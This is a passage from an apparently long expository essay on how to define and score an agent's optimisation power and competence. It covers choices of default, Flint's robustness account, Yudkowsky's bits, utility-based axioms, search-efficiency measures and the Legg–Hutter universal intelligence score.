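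These defaults can give very different results for the same behaviour. Suppose the heater, left on all the time, would eventually bring the winter room to 30°C, and the room again closes half the remaining temperature gap every four hours. The table shows what the room's temperature would be at eight in the morning under each default, when the thermostat has actually kept it at 20°C.

| Default | Room at eight | Difference the thermostat makes |
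|---|---|---|
| The room as it was at midnight | 20°C | None |
| The thermostat does nothing, with the heater off | −2.5°C | 22.5 degrees warmer |
| The thermostat does nothing, with the heater on | 27.5°C | 7.5 degrees cooler |
| The thermostat switches at random, with the heater on half the time | About 12.5°C | About 7.5 degrees warmer |
| Someone has removed the thermostat and the heater | −2.5°C | 22.5 degrees warmer |

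If the goal is a temperature between 19°C and 21°C, every default except the earlier state puts the room outside that range, so the thermostat has achieved something relative to any of those defaults. The choice among them still affects how much it has achieved, which matters for scoring.

**The earlier state** is the easiest default to observe, but using it credits an agent with every change since then, including those that would have happened anyway, and gives no credit for preventing a change. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that someone who turns $1,000 into $1 million deserves more credit than someone who has $1 million and does nothing. That seems right, but a third person might have kept $1 million through a crash that would otherwise have taken half of it. Measured against the earlier state, this person would get no more credit than the one who did nothing.

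Using **doing nothing** as the default solves that problem and credits the agent with whatever its actions add. But it is often unclear what doing nothing would be. The thermostat, for example, might leave the heater on or off. This default also fails when staying still is the achievement. In musical statues, the winner does what a person doing nothing would do, and so gets no credit.

**Acting at random** credits the agent for choosing well, and it works even if no action counts as doing nothing. But the result depends on how we list the actions. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. We might compare the friend with a driver who turns at random at each intersection. If the actions are instead movements of the steering wheel, the random driver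 will crash in the first street, and if they are contractions of single muscles, the car will never start. Each change makes the friend look more impressive, even though the friend drives no better. A comment under Demski's post makes a similar point about a child who struggles to pick something up. An adult who had to choose the force of each muscle would probably do worse than the child.

**Removing the agent** credits it with everything that depends on its presence, including effects it does nothing to produce. A guard asleep at the gate may still keep burglars away if they can't see that his eyes are closed. The result also depends on what would take the agent's place. When an excellent bus driver is ill, the company sends another driver and the passengers arrive at about the same time, so the first driver gets little credit for getting them there. For judging a friend's competence, another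 commenter suggests imagining what a typical person would do in the friend's situation. This is sensible, but it builds a comparison with other people into a measure that looks absolute.

The measure also depends on when the default starts. Suppose a caretaker opens the windows of a heated house at noon and closes them at two, and gets the house warm again by evening. If the default starts at noon, the caretaker has contributed nothing, because the house would have been warm anyway, but if it starts at two, when the house is cold and the windows are open, the caretaker gets credit for warming it. The deliberative stit is evaluated separately at each moment, so the caretaker can count as seeing to it at two that the house will be warm. But a measure that restarts the default at every step and adds up only the gains would let an agent get unlimited credit by repeatedly causing problems and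 then solving them.

### Finding the agent first

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that working out the default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To express this difference, we would have to know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place by default. But knowing what makes some tasks harder than others is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure.

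Another commenter worries that the default exists only in the observer's mind, because someone who knew everything about the world would be certain that a room-tidying robot was going to tidy a particular room and would see no other possibility to compare this with. The reply is that the default is what would happen to the room without the robot, and being certain of what the robot will do doesn't change that. Anyone who distrusts imaginary situations can run a controlled experiment, recording what happens to a messy room with the robot in it, then recreating the same mess and recording what happens without the robot.

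The experiment works well for robots that someone can carry in and out of rooms, but it doesn't help with events that happen only once, such as a person's career. It also requires the experimenter to know which object in the room is the robot.

Demski turns this last point into a general objection. The visitor on the way to the airport can't predict any of the friend's turns but is confident of arriving on time. If we used the visitor's actual beliefs as the default, they would include the belief that the friend knows the way, so arriving on time would be no surprise and the friend would get no credit. To build a useful default, the visitor has to forget the friend's abilities but keep everything else, including the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", since one must "draw a circle around the agent in order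 to selectively forget it". He concludes that we can use such a measure to check a suspected agent but not to find agents in the first place.

The logic of seeing to it that is open to the same objection, because its models begin with a list of agents and their choices. Balbiani and colleagues even show that, with at least two agents, we can define what is settled in terms of choices alone:

□A ↔ [1][0]A

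A is settled exactly when agent 1's choice guarantees that agent 0's choice guarantees A. Agent 1 can't restrict agent 0's options, so only facts that hold whatever anyone does can meet this condition. The logic's nearest equivalent to a default is therefore defined in terms of the agents' choices, which have to be specified first.

This problem matters most when we use the default to search an unfamiliar system for agents, because we would have to identify the agent before we could construct the default. It matters less when we judge a person's competence, because we have already decided what belongs to the agent. Any doubt about the agent's boundary still makes the default uncertain. If we imagine a delivery company removed, for instance, we must decide whether its drivers vanish, stay at home or work for a competitor, and each answer gives a different default.

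Demski's own proposal, endorsement, does not require imagining the world without the agent. An observer, Alice, treats Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice once she learned of it, supposing she had the same goal. For example, someone who wanted a room at 20°C and had no thermometer would copy the thermostat when it switched the heater on. Alice can use her actual beliefs, including anything she knows about Bob.

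But a reader points out that Alice won't endorse Bob's chess moves if she plays better than he does, even if he is trying hard to win. Another objects that children are clearly agents, although adults do most things more competently. Demski answers that children often do surprise adults when pursuing their own goals, and that otherwise Alice could judge from a more limited point of view, with less time, memory or data. This approach removes the need for a default, but the verdict then depends on how capable the observer is.

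### Targets that withstand disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on.

One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly changing an estimate x by a small amount in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². With his settings, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and eventually settles at about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it again ends at about 1.414. Flint's claim that any starting number will work isn't quite right, because an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and an estimate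 of 0 never moves, since the slope there is zero. These exceptions illustrate his remark that every basin has an edge.

A construction crew is a more familiar case. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew will rebuild it the next day, and the house will still match the plan. But if someone moves one billiard ball while others are rolling, the balls will probably all stop in different places than they otherwise would have.

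This account handles the heated room well. We can see that the thermostat is doing something by opening a window for ten minutes and watching the temperature return to 20°C, so we don't have to imagine the room without it. A review under Flint's essay adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that remains in the basin after a disturbance will head for the target anyway. A tester can therefore start the system in many different states instead of disturbing it partway through.

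Flint's account also handles a case Daniel Filan raised against some definitions of optimization. A bottle cap keeps in water that might otherwise spill, so a definition that compares the outcome with what would happen without the cap would count the cap as an optimizer. Under Flint's definition, the capped bottle is not an optimizing system, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, which makes the target no smaller than the set of starting states, and because a drop that gets out has no tendency to return.

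The unheated room is a more awkward case because it counts as an optimizing system with a target of −10°C. It drifts towards that temperature from any starting temperature, and does so again after someone warms it with a hairdryer. Flint accepts such results, and one of his own examples is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* also accepts them, but treats them as the boring kind of optimization and agents as the interesting kind.

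Demski agrees that Flint's account doesn't need an unnatural default in which someone has deleted the agent. But the account avoids this by describing the system as a whole, whereas competence belongs to an agent. Dovetail's *Optimization* separates optimization from the optimizer by reserving "optimizer" for a particular region of a system to which we can attribute the optimization. Flint doubts that there is always such a region. A tree grows towards its full size from many starting states and recovers from losing branches, but it doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

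When Flint discusses what an agent contributes, he does use a default, comparing what happens with the agent to what happens without it. He adds a robot to the valley and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier in the way, the ball alone will stop, but the robot can lift it over. Flint concludes that the valley is more robust with the robot than without it.

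His account may still help us find the agent. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill instead, and the whole system would then pursue this new target just as robustly. Flint calls this property retargetability and suggests that it may be a sign of something like an agent. Turning a thermostat's dial slightly also changes the system's target, but no small change to the walls of the room does. Retargetability also helps with another of Filan's examples, the liver of a person who is working to make money. The person would fail without it, but a small change to the liver would not give the person a different goal. We could therefore look for the part that sets the target, and only then ask what would happen without it. This method is less useful for trees, because changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require changing the genes in all of its cells at once.

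The review under *The ground of optimization* also objects that Flint's target states, like Kralisch's goal states, do not allow for degrees of success, and that his definition leaves out learning. The reviewer thinks an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. An ordinary thermostat meets Flint's definition in the winter room, but if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would make a cold room colder.

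## Scoring success in one environment

Once we have fixed the agent, the goal and the default, we can score how well the agent did in one environment. Suppose a rare seedling has a 1/4 chance of surviving the winter by itself, and a gardener raises this to 3/4. Four common scores give the gardener 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 1.5. The scores use different units, and they can also rank the same two agents differently.

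### Probability, utility and gain

The simplest score is the probability of reaching the goal states, which is 0.75 for the gardener. We can estimate it from repeated trials. But it treats every success alike, so a seedling that survives with one leaf counts as much as one that flowers.

Expected utility allows for degrees of success. We give each outcome a number, its utility, and average these numbers, weighting each by the outcome's probability. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, the gardener's expected utility is again 0.75. But if a third of the surviving plants are sickly, and a sickly plant has utility 0.5, the expected utility falls to (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.625.

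John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers from choices between gambles. If someone has no preference between a guaranteed sickly plant and a coin toss that yields either a healthy plant or a dead one, the sickly plant's utility is halfway between the other two. These choices don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On a scale from 100 to 200, the gardener's 0.75 becomes 175. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that only ratios of differences in utility are real, and that any score that changes with the scale is suspect.

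The gain over the default is the agent's expected utility minus the default's, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the gain, but multiplying them all by a constant does. The agent also gets no credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway, such as the sun rising. However, the environment limits how large the gain can be. If the seedling had a 90% chance without help, even the best gardener could add only 0.1.

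### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes scoring an outcome by how improbable it would be to do at least as well without any optimisation. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, according to the agent's preferences.
2. Add up the default probabilities of the outcome the agent got and of every outcome at least as good.
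3. Take the base-2 logarithm of one divided by this total.

As a formula, the optimisation power of an outcome x is

−log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

and its unit is the bit. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means that the agent has hit a target half the size.

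Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities can be tiny. Someone who rearranged the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

When the number of outcomes is finite, he lets us simply count them. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that if we added a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break to the outcomes, anything that left the laws intact would seem to have hit a tiny target. The post avoids this problem by using the default probabilities, which give the extra outcomes almost no weight.

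To score an action with an uncertain result, we average the bits over its possible outcomes. Survival is worth 2 bits, because its default probability is 1/4. Death is worth 0, because every outcome is at least as good. The gardener's expected optimisation power is therefore

(3/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 0) = 1.5 bits

An average in bits is hard to interpret unless we also know the default's average. An untended seedling also gets a positive score, (1/4 × 2) + (3/4 × 0) = 0.5 bits, so the gardener has added only 1 bit. With eight equally likely outcomes, chance alone averages 1.09 bits.

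The score can also depend heavily on a small probability that nobody has measured. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an observer thinks a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a robot, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. If the observer had put the chance at 1 in a million, the same robot would score about 20 bits. In both cases, the robot raises the probability of a tidy room by almost 1.

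Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that something was optimising. A reader of his essay objects that this resembles a common misuse of p-values, because it ignores how likely the outcome would be if an optimiser were present. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects more broadly that Yudkowsky's account describes how to infer the presence of an optimiser but doesn't help with tasks such as measuring the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact bits for most real problems and offers the idea as a standard to approximate.

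### When bits and utility disagree

Suppose there are three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. One agent always gets the middle outcome. Another gets the worst outcome half the time and the best outcome the other half. The middle outcome scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits, and the best scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

| | Expected utility | Gain over the default | Expected optimisation power |
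|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 bits |
| Half worst, half best | 2 | −0.33 | 0.79 bits |

The second agent gets more bits, although it does worse than the default on average. The first agent does better than the default but gets fewer bits than the default does.

The disagreement arises because bits depend only on the order of the outcomes. If the middle outcome were worth 1 instead of 3, the gamble would have the higher expected utility, but the scores in bits would stay the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* holds that the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

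A commenter under the same post argues that optimisation need not involve utilities. On this view, a process optimises if it moves the world up an ordering, and only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. Suppose five states, A to E, are ranked from worst to best. The ranking alone doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the steps between neighbouring states are equal, the two gambles are equally good, but if E is slightly better than that, the second gamble is better.

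This distinction favours utilities for judging agents, since most agents act without knowing exactly what will happen. *Order-theoretic optimization* likewise acknowledges that an ordering shows whether a system is improving, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires probabilities or utilities as well. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) questions whether a definition based only on an ordering is very useful.

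Yudkowsky himself suggests a different score for cases where we know the utilities. We rank plans by expected utility and ask what share of all possible plans would do at least as well as the agent's. This correctly ranks always getting the middle outcome above the gamble. However, we have to supply the probabilities, a drawback he raises in an earlier essay, also called *Optimization* (2008). If the agent understands the world better than we do, we will underestimate its plans. We also have to specify the possible plans and the weight each gets.

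The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum discussion, gives a practical reason to care about the size of an improvement. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, and then the AI would be nothing to fear. A commenter replies that the small gain is due to the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That is true, but predicting how much an agent will change the world still requires converting bits into utility.

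### Six conditions for a score

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published in August 2023, looks for a score that uses utilities without simply repeating them. Its model was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which gives everyone the same unit for very different messages. The sequel sets out six formal conditions for a score that depends on the default probabilities, the probabilities given the agent's action, and the utilities:

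1. Continuity: a small change in any of the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
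5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if the agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

The second and third conditions are needed because the scale of utility is arbitrary. The sixth holds exactly when an action's score is the average of separate scores for its outcomes, just as Shannon's entropy is the average information in a set of messages. An informal seventh condition requires the score to be "interesting and not weird".

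Optimisation power meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. It fails the fourth because the default scores above zero, and the fifth because of the gamble in the table. It fails the first because the score drops suddenly when two outcomes tie. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, even if the middle outcome's utility rises to 3.9 or 3.99. If it reaches 4, the top two outcomes tie and the score drops to 0.58 bits.

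Proposition 1 of the sequel states that the scores meeting all six conditions are exactly those of the form

score = c × (expected utility given the action − expected utility under the default)

where c is a positive number that may depend on the default and the utilities, but not on the action. (The sequel words this as the expected value of a rescaled utility function whose default average is zero.) In other words, the score is the gain over the default in some choice of units.

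In outline, the proof starts from the sixth condition, which makes an action's score an average of scores for individual outcomes. The fifth requires these outcome scores to rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting 3 for certain is as good as a 3/4 chance of 4 and a 1/4 chance of 0, so the middle outcome's score must be 3/4 of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best's. The same reasoning fixes every other outcome's score relative to those two, which leaves only a zero and a unit to choose. The fourth condition sets the zero at the default's expected utility. The second and third require the unit to adjust when someone rescales the utilities, and the first requires it to change smoothly.

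This does not rule out such a score. For example, we can divide the gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, and the result meets all six conditions. The gardener then scores 0.5 on any scale. The sequel presents the proposition as fairly strong evidence that such a score would tell us nothing we couldn't learn from expected utility directly. It is not proof, because "interesting" has no formal definition and c could depend on the default in some revealing way.

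Strictly speaking, we also have to leave out agents that find all outcomes equally good. The fourth condition gives them a score of zero whatever they do. But if we shrink another agent's utilities towards zero, the second condition keeps its score the same, so continuity would force that score to be zero too.

Two suggestions by commenters under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* are particular choices of c. One divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the default, a measure of how much utility varies by chance. For the seedling this is 0.43, so the gardener scores 1.15. The other divides the gain by the largest possible gain, giving 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3. Both fail in some extreme cases, such as when the default already guarantees the best outcome. In a single environment with a fixed default and goal, c is one number, so all such scores rank agents identically. The rankings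 can differ only when we compare results from different environments, such as one where a seedling usually dies and one where it usually lives.

### Other ways of using utilities

Some proposals drop one or more of the conditions. The researcher Alex Altair tried defining optimisation power as how fast expected utility changes, relative to its current size. The sequel's version divides the gain by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. If death is worth 0 and survival 1, the gardener scores 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. Adding 1 to both utilities lowers the score to 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, although the chances of survival are the same.

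*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries weighting the bits by utility. It measures utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With only two outcomes, the good one supplies all of it, so the gardener gets 0 bits. Adding a third outcome with a utility of −100 and no chance of happening raises the score for survival to 1.99 bits. The post rejects the score because of this sensitivity, but it wrongly claims that a bad enough zero-probability outcome can push the score as low as we like. Under the formula, such an outcome brings the score closer to the ordinary number of bits.

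A third approach, by John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome, using a code designed for those probabilities. For the gardener, the average description is 0.5 bits shorter than under the default, a saving equal to the gain. If survival were worth 10 instead of 1, the saving would be 5 bits, so the result still depends on the unit of utility we chose.

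Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the sequel presents, drops only convex-linearity. It first measures how much an action disturbs the default, regardless of any goal. The agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced at least as high an expected utility. An agent that causes a lot of change for a small benefit scores low, because most of the change was unnecessary.

For the disturbance, the sequel uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each outcome, we divide the default probability by the new one, take the base-2 logarithm, multiply by the default probability, and add up the results. The gardener's case has only two outcomes, so the least disturbance that does as well is the one the gardener actually caused:

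(1/4 × log₂(1/3)) + (3/4 × log₂ 3) = 0.79 bits

In the three-outcome case, the agent that always gets the middle outcome has replaced an even spread with a certainty. But it could have reached the same expected utility of 3 by giving the worst outcome a probability of 1/6, the middle 1/3 and the best 1/2. That disturbance is only 0.14 bits, which is the agent's score. When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would return expected utility to the default level. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so Garrabrant's measure ranks the two agents in the same order as expected utility.

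Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear. Suppose the gardener tosses a coin each autumn to decide whether to look after the seedling, so that its chance of survival becomes 1/2. Convex-linearity would give this gardener half of 0.79, or about 0.4 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 0.19. So there are no scores for individual outcomes that we could average to get the score for an action. This hardly matters unless we want the analogy with information theory. A more practical difficulty is that, with this divergence, any agent certain to get the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, whether the default probability of that outcome was one in two or one in a million, unless it was already certain. The sequel allows other measures of disturbance, and the same divergence taken in the opposite direction would give 1 bit in the first case and 20 bits in the second.

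### Equally good results, unequal difficulty

None of these scores directly measures how hard it was to get the result. A reader of the sequel imagines someone who wants as much income as possible and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but the reader asks why the robbery should count as less optimisation when it is so much harder to carry out.

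The reply is that wanting to measure difficulty may be reasonable, but your ability to rob people is not very impressive if you neither enjoy it nor make much money from it. A further suggestion is that a good result is indirect evidence of a wide range of options, because people try to get good results and rarely try to do difficult things for their own sake. For competence, the first reason seems enough, because the robber has been less successful at the stated goal. If we are interested in skill at robbery, we should make a successful robbery the goal, and the menial job would then score nothing.

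The next objection is harder to answer. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons that take the same effort to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other delivers a taco, yet pressing the first scores vastly more bits. That difference depends on the default, which is again hard to choose. If nobody would otherwise press anything, the best possible world is extremely improbable and the score is enormous. If someone would otherwise press one of the buttons at random, the first is worth 1 bit and the second 0, which seems right for a choice between two buttons.

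Even with the right default, a random guess can be equally likely to solve two problems that differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Suppose each problem has exactly one correct answer among the roughly one million strings of 20 zeros and ones. A random guess has the same chance in both cases, so either correct answer is worth 20 bits. But a pocket calculator can subtract, while no known method solves every large satisfiability problem quickly.

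Yudkowsky accepted in the comments under his essay that effort is a different thing to measure. A problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another, and chess might look pointless to a mind far beyond ours. He notes that a program can now play perfect checkers, and that by the effort standard it would need no optimisation power, because it finds its moves as automatically as water runs downhill. He also distinguishes bits from what impresses people. People are impressed by the work Deep Blue's programmers did once, but the program has to optimise every game separately.

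This is a good defence of bits as a record of what an agent achieved, but it is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do next. If a system gets twenty bits at subtraction, we still know almost nothing about whether it can get twenty bits at satisfiability. The same issue arises when agents differ only in their goals. Another commenter imagines two otherwise identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. The reply is that the first probably does have more optimisation power, so comparisons across goals can be unfair.

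### Counting the cost of the search

In his earlier essay, Yudkowsky proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and calls the result intelligence. He considers evolution stupid by human standards because it needed far more time and material than human engineers do, although engineers could not yet build a butterfly. A commenter observes that without an adjustment like this, the best method would usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. In the 2012 discussion, others reply that the environment already imposes limits. If someone will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer, the AI scores zero. This approach can score a whole system with its hardware and a deadline, but not a method in the abstract, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different results.

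Dividing bits by time can give a lower score to an agent that searches longer and finds a better result. A random searcher that makes twice as many tries can expect to hit a target half the size, which is only one bit more. So an agent that gets 20 bits in 10 hours has a rate of 2 bits an hour, while one that continues for another 10 hours and reaches 21 bits has a rate of only 1.05, even if both searched much better than chance.

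Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, instead compare the agent's costs with those of a random searcher. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(expected cost of a random search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

A K of 0 is chance performance, and with each additional unit the agent needs only a tenth as many steps, or a tenth as much of a physical quantity such as energy, to reach the goal. If we count each winter as one try, getting a surviving seedling takes four tries on average without the gardener and 4/3 with the gardener. The ratio is 3, so K is log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48.

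K is simply related to optimisation power when every try uses the same resources. A random searcher takes about a million tries to hit a 20-bit target. If an agent hits it after 1,024 tries, subtracting log₂ 1,024 = 10 from the 20 bits leaves a 10-bit advantage over chance, which is equivalent to a K of about 3. A random searcher has no advantage on average, however long it continues.

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply K to amoebas following a chemical signal and to flatworms regrowing their heads in water containing barium. In their models, these organisms are between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficient than a random search, so K runs from about 2.3 to 21. They warn that K "is only as good as the null model", which here is the model of the random search. The random search must face the same constraints as the agent and use the same resources for each move. If nine tenths of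 its moves were wasted on actions that the agent's body makes impossible, K would rise by 1 even though the agent did no better.

They also claim that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task, because both costs grow with the number of possibilities. But the two costs need not grow at the same rate. In one guessing game, for example, the player learns after each guess whether the hidden number is higher or lower. A player who always halves the remaining range needs up to 10 guesses for a number between 1 and 1,000, while random guessing takes 1,000 on average, so K is at least 2. For a number up to a million, the same method needs up to 20 guesses and random guessing takes a million on average, so K is at least 4.7. K also does not solve the problem of subtraction and satisfiability. A calculator that finds its answer in one try gets a K of 6, while a program that solves the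 harder problem in 1,024 tries gets only 3.

Adding scores across tasks also needs care. Chis-Ciure and Levin show that K adds over independent stages if the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. When one stage simply follows another, the overall ratio usually isn't that product, because the costs are summed. If a random search takes 1,000 steps in each of two stages and the agent takes 10 in each, K is 2 for each stage. The total costs are 2,000 and 20 steps, so K for the whole task is also 2, not 4.

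*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also measures from a random searcher, but adds a perfect one at the other end. Its parameter β is the chance that an agent picks the best available option. The rest of the time, the agent picks at random and succeeds with probability r, so its overall chance of success is

β + (1 − β)r

If we describe the gardener this way, with r = 1/4, β is 2/3, the same as the gain divided by the largest possible gain. In this model, a higher β is a greater advantage when good options are rarer. An agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds almost three times as often as one with a β of 0.3 when good options are very rare, about twice as often when a quarter of options are good, and equally often when all of them are. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) is more abstract. In it, an optimising power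 k of 0 leaves the default unchanged, and expected utility approaches the maximum as k grows. It can do so in more than one way, so we cannot predict from k alone how well an agent will do at a given level in between.

A measure can also compare an agent's search with the best possible one. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) divides the theoretical minimum number of turns by the number a model used, and gives zero if the model's final answers are not all correct. In the guessing game, someone who takes 20 guesses when 10 would have been enough gets 0.5, and someone who always halves the remaining range gets 1, whether there are a thousand numbers or a million. This accounts for task size better than K does, but it requires knowing the minimum, which is rarely possible outside artificial problems.

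Where nobody knows the optimum, human performance can take its place. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of moves an AI system needs to solve an unfamiliar game with the number people need. Moves stand in for data, time, computing power and risk. They are easy to compare between people and machines, but a system that computes for an hour between moves scores the same as one that answers immediately, if both solve the game in the same number of moves. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) would count that computing. It divides the physical work an agent does on its surroundings by the amount of information the agent irreversibly processes. A second version counts only work towards a given goal.

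## Combining many environments into one absolute score

An agent can get a perfect score in a single environment without paying any attention to it. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves this for deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations and rewards. His Lemma 2 states that for any agent A in any such environment, there is an agent B that earns the same total reward although its actions never depend on what it observes. The proof is short:

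1. Let A play in the environment and write down its actions in order.
2. Define B as the agent that performs those actions in that order, whatever it observes.
3. The environment receives the same actions from both agents, so it gives both the same rewards.

Suppose a skilled player finishes a video game that has no random events. A machine that presses the same buttons at the same moments will get the same score. But if someone moves a wall into the path, the machine will walk into it instead of going around it as the player would.

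If the game itself moves the wall at random before each attempt, the lemma no longer applies, and the machine will usually fail. A game with a wall in one of ten equally likely places is equivalent to ten games that each have a weight of one tenth. A single random environment can therefore test general competence to some extent, but only because it combines several environments, using weights its designer chose.

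### The Legg–Hutter score

Alexander suggests letting environments vote on which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter instead add up an agent's results across all environments a computer could in principle simulate.

Legg and Hutter model an environment as a set of probabilities. Most such sets have no finite description, so nobody could use them in a test, and they keep only those that a program can compute. This still allows for chance, because a program can compute that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads even though it can't predict the next toss. Infinitely many environments remain, and there is no limit to how complex they can be.

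The next step, scoring the agent in each environment, requires comparing early rewards with later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has a total of 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are 900 and 936.

A common solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying a reward by 0.95 for each round of delay. A reward ten rounds away then counts for 60% of its value, and one a hundred rounds away for 0.6%. The agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any discount rate, some tasks require planning further ahead than the rate encourages. Legg and Hutter therefore drop discounting and include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How that reward is divided between early and late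 rounds then depends on the environment. The agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward there, which is between 0 and 1.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. So Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They measure an environment's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, which they call the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. On their reference machine, no program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1.

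The score of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum is over all the environments μ, K(μ) is the complexity of an environment, and V(π, μ) is the policy's value in it. Because their environments include the goal, the sum covers different goals as well. Chess in which the aim is to win and chess in which the aim is to lose are separate terms.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the score with simple agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one term in the sum and has a small weight. They expect a higher score from a basic learner that records the rewards following each action and usually repeats the most rewarding action. This learner can benefit from simple patterns in many environments.

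The basic learner still does badly in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because its records do not include its own previous action. It also does badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger one. Climbing and then sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting for two rounds, but the learner looks only one round ahead. Agents with more memory and foresight should score higher. These comparisons are informal, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They do not know how well people would score.

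AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history so far, weights them by simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate exact Legg–Hutter scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but if we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them.

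### Why simple environments get more weight

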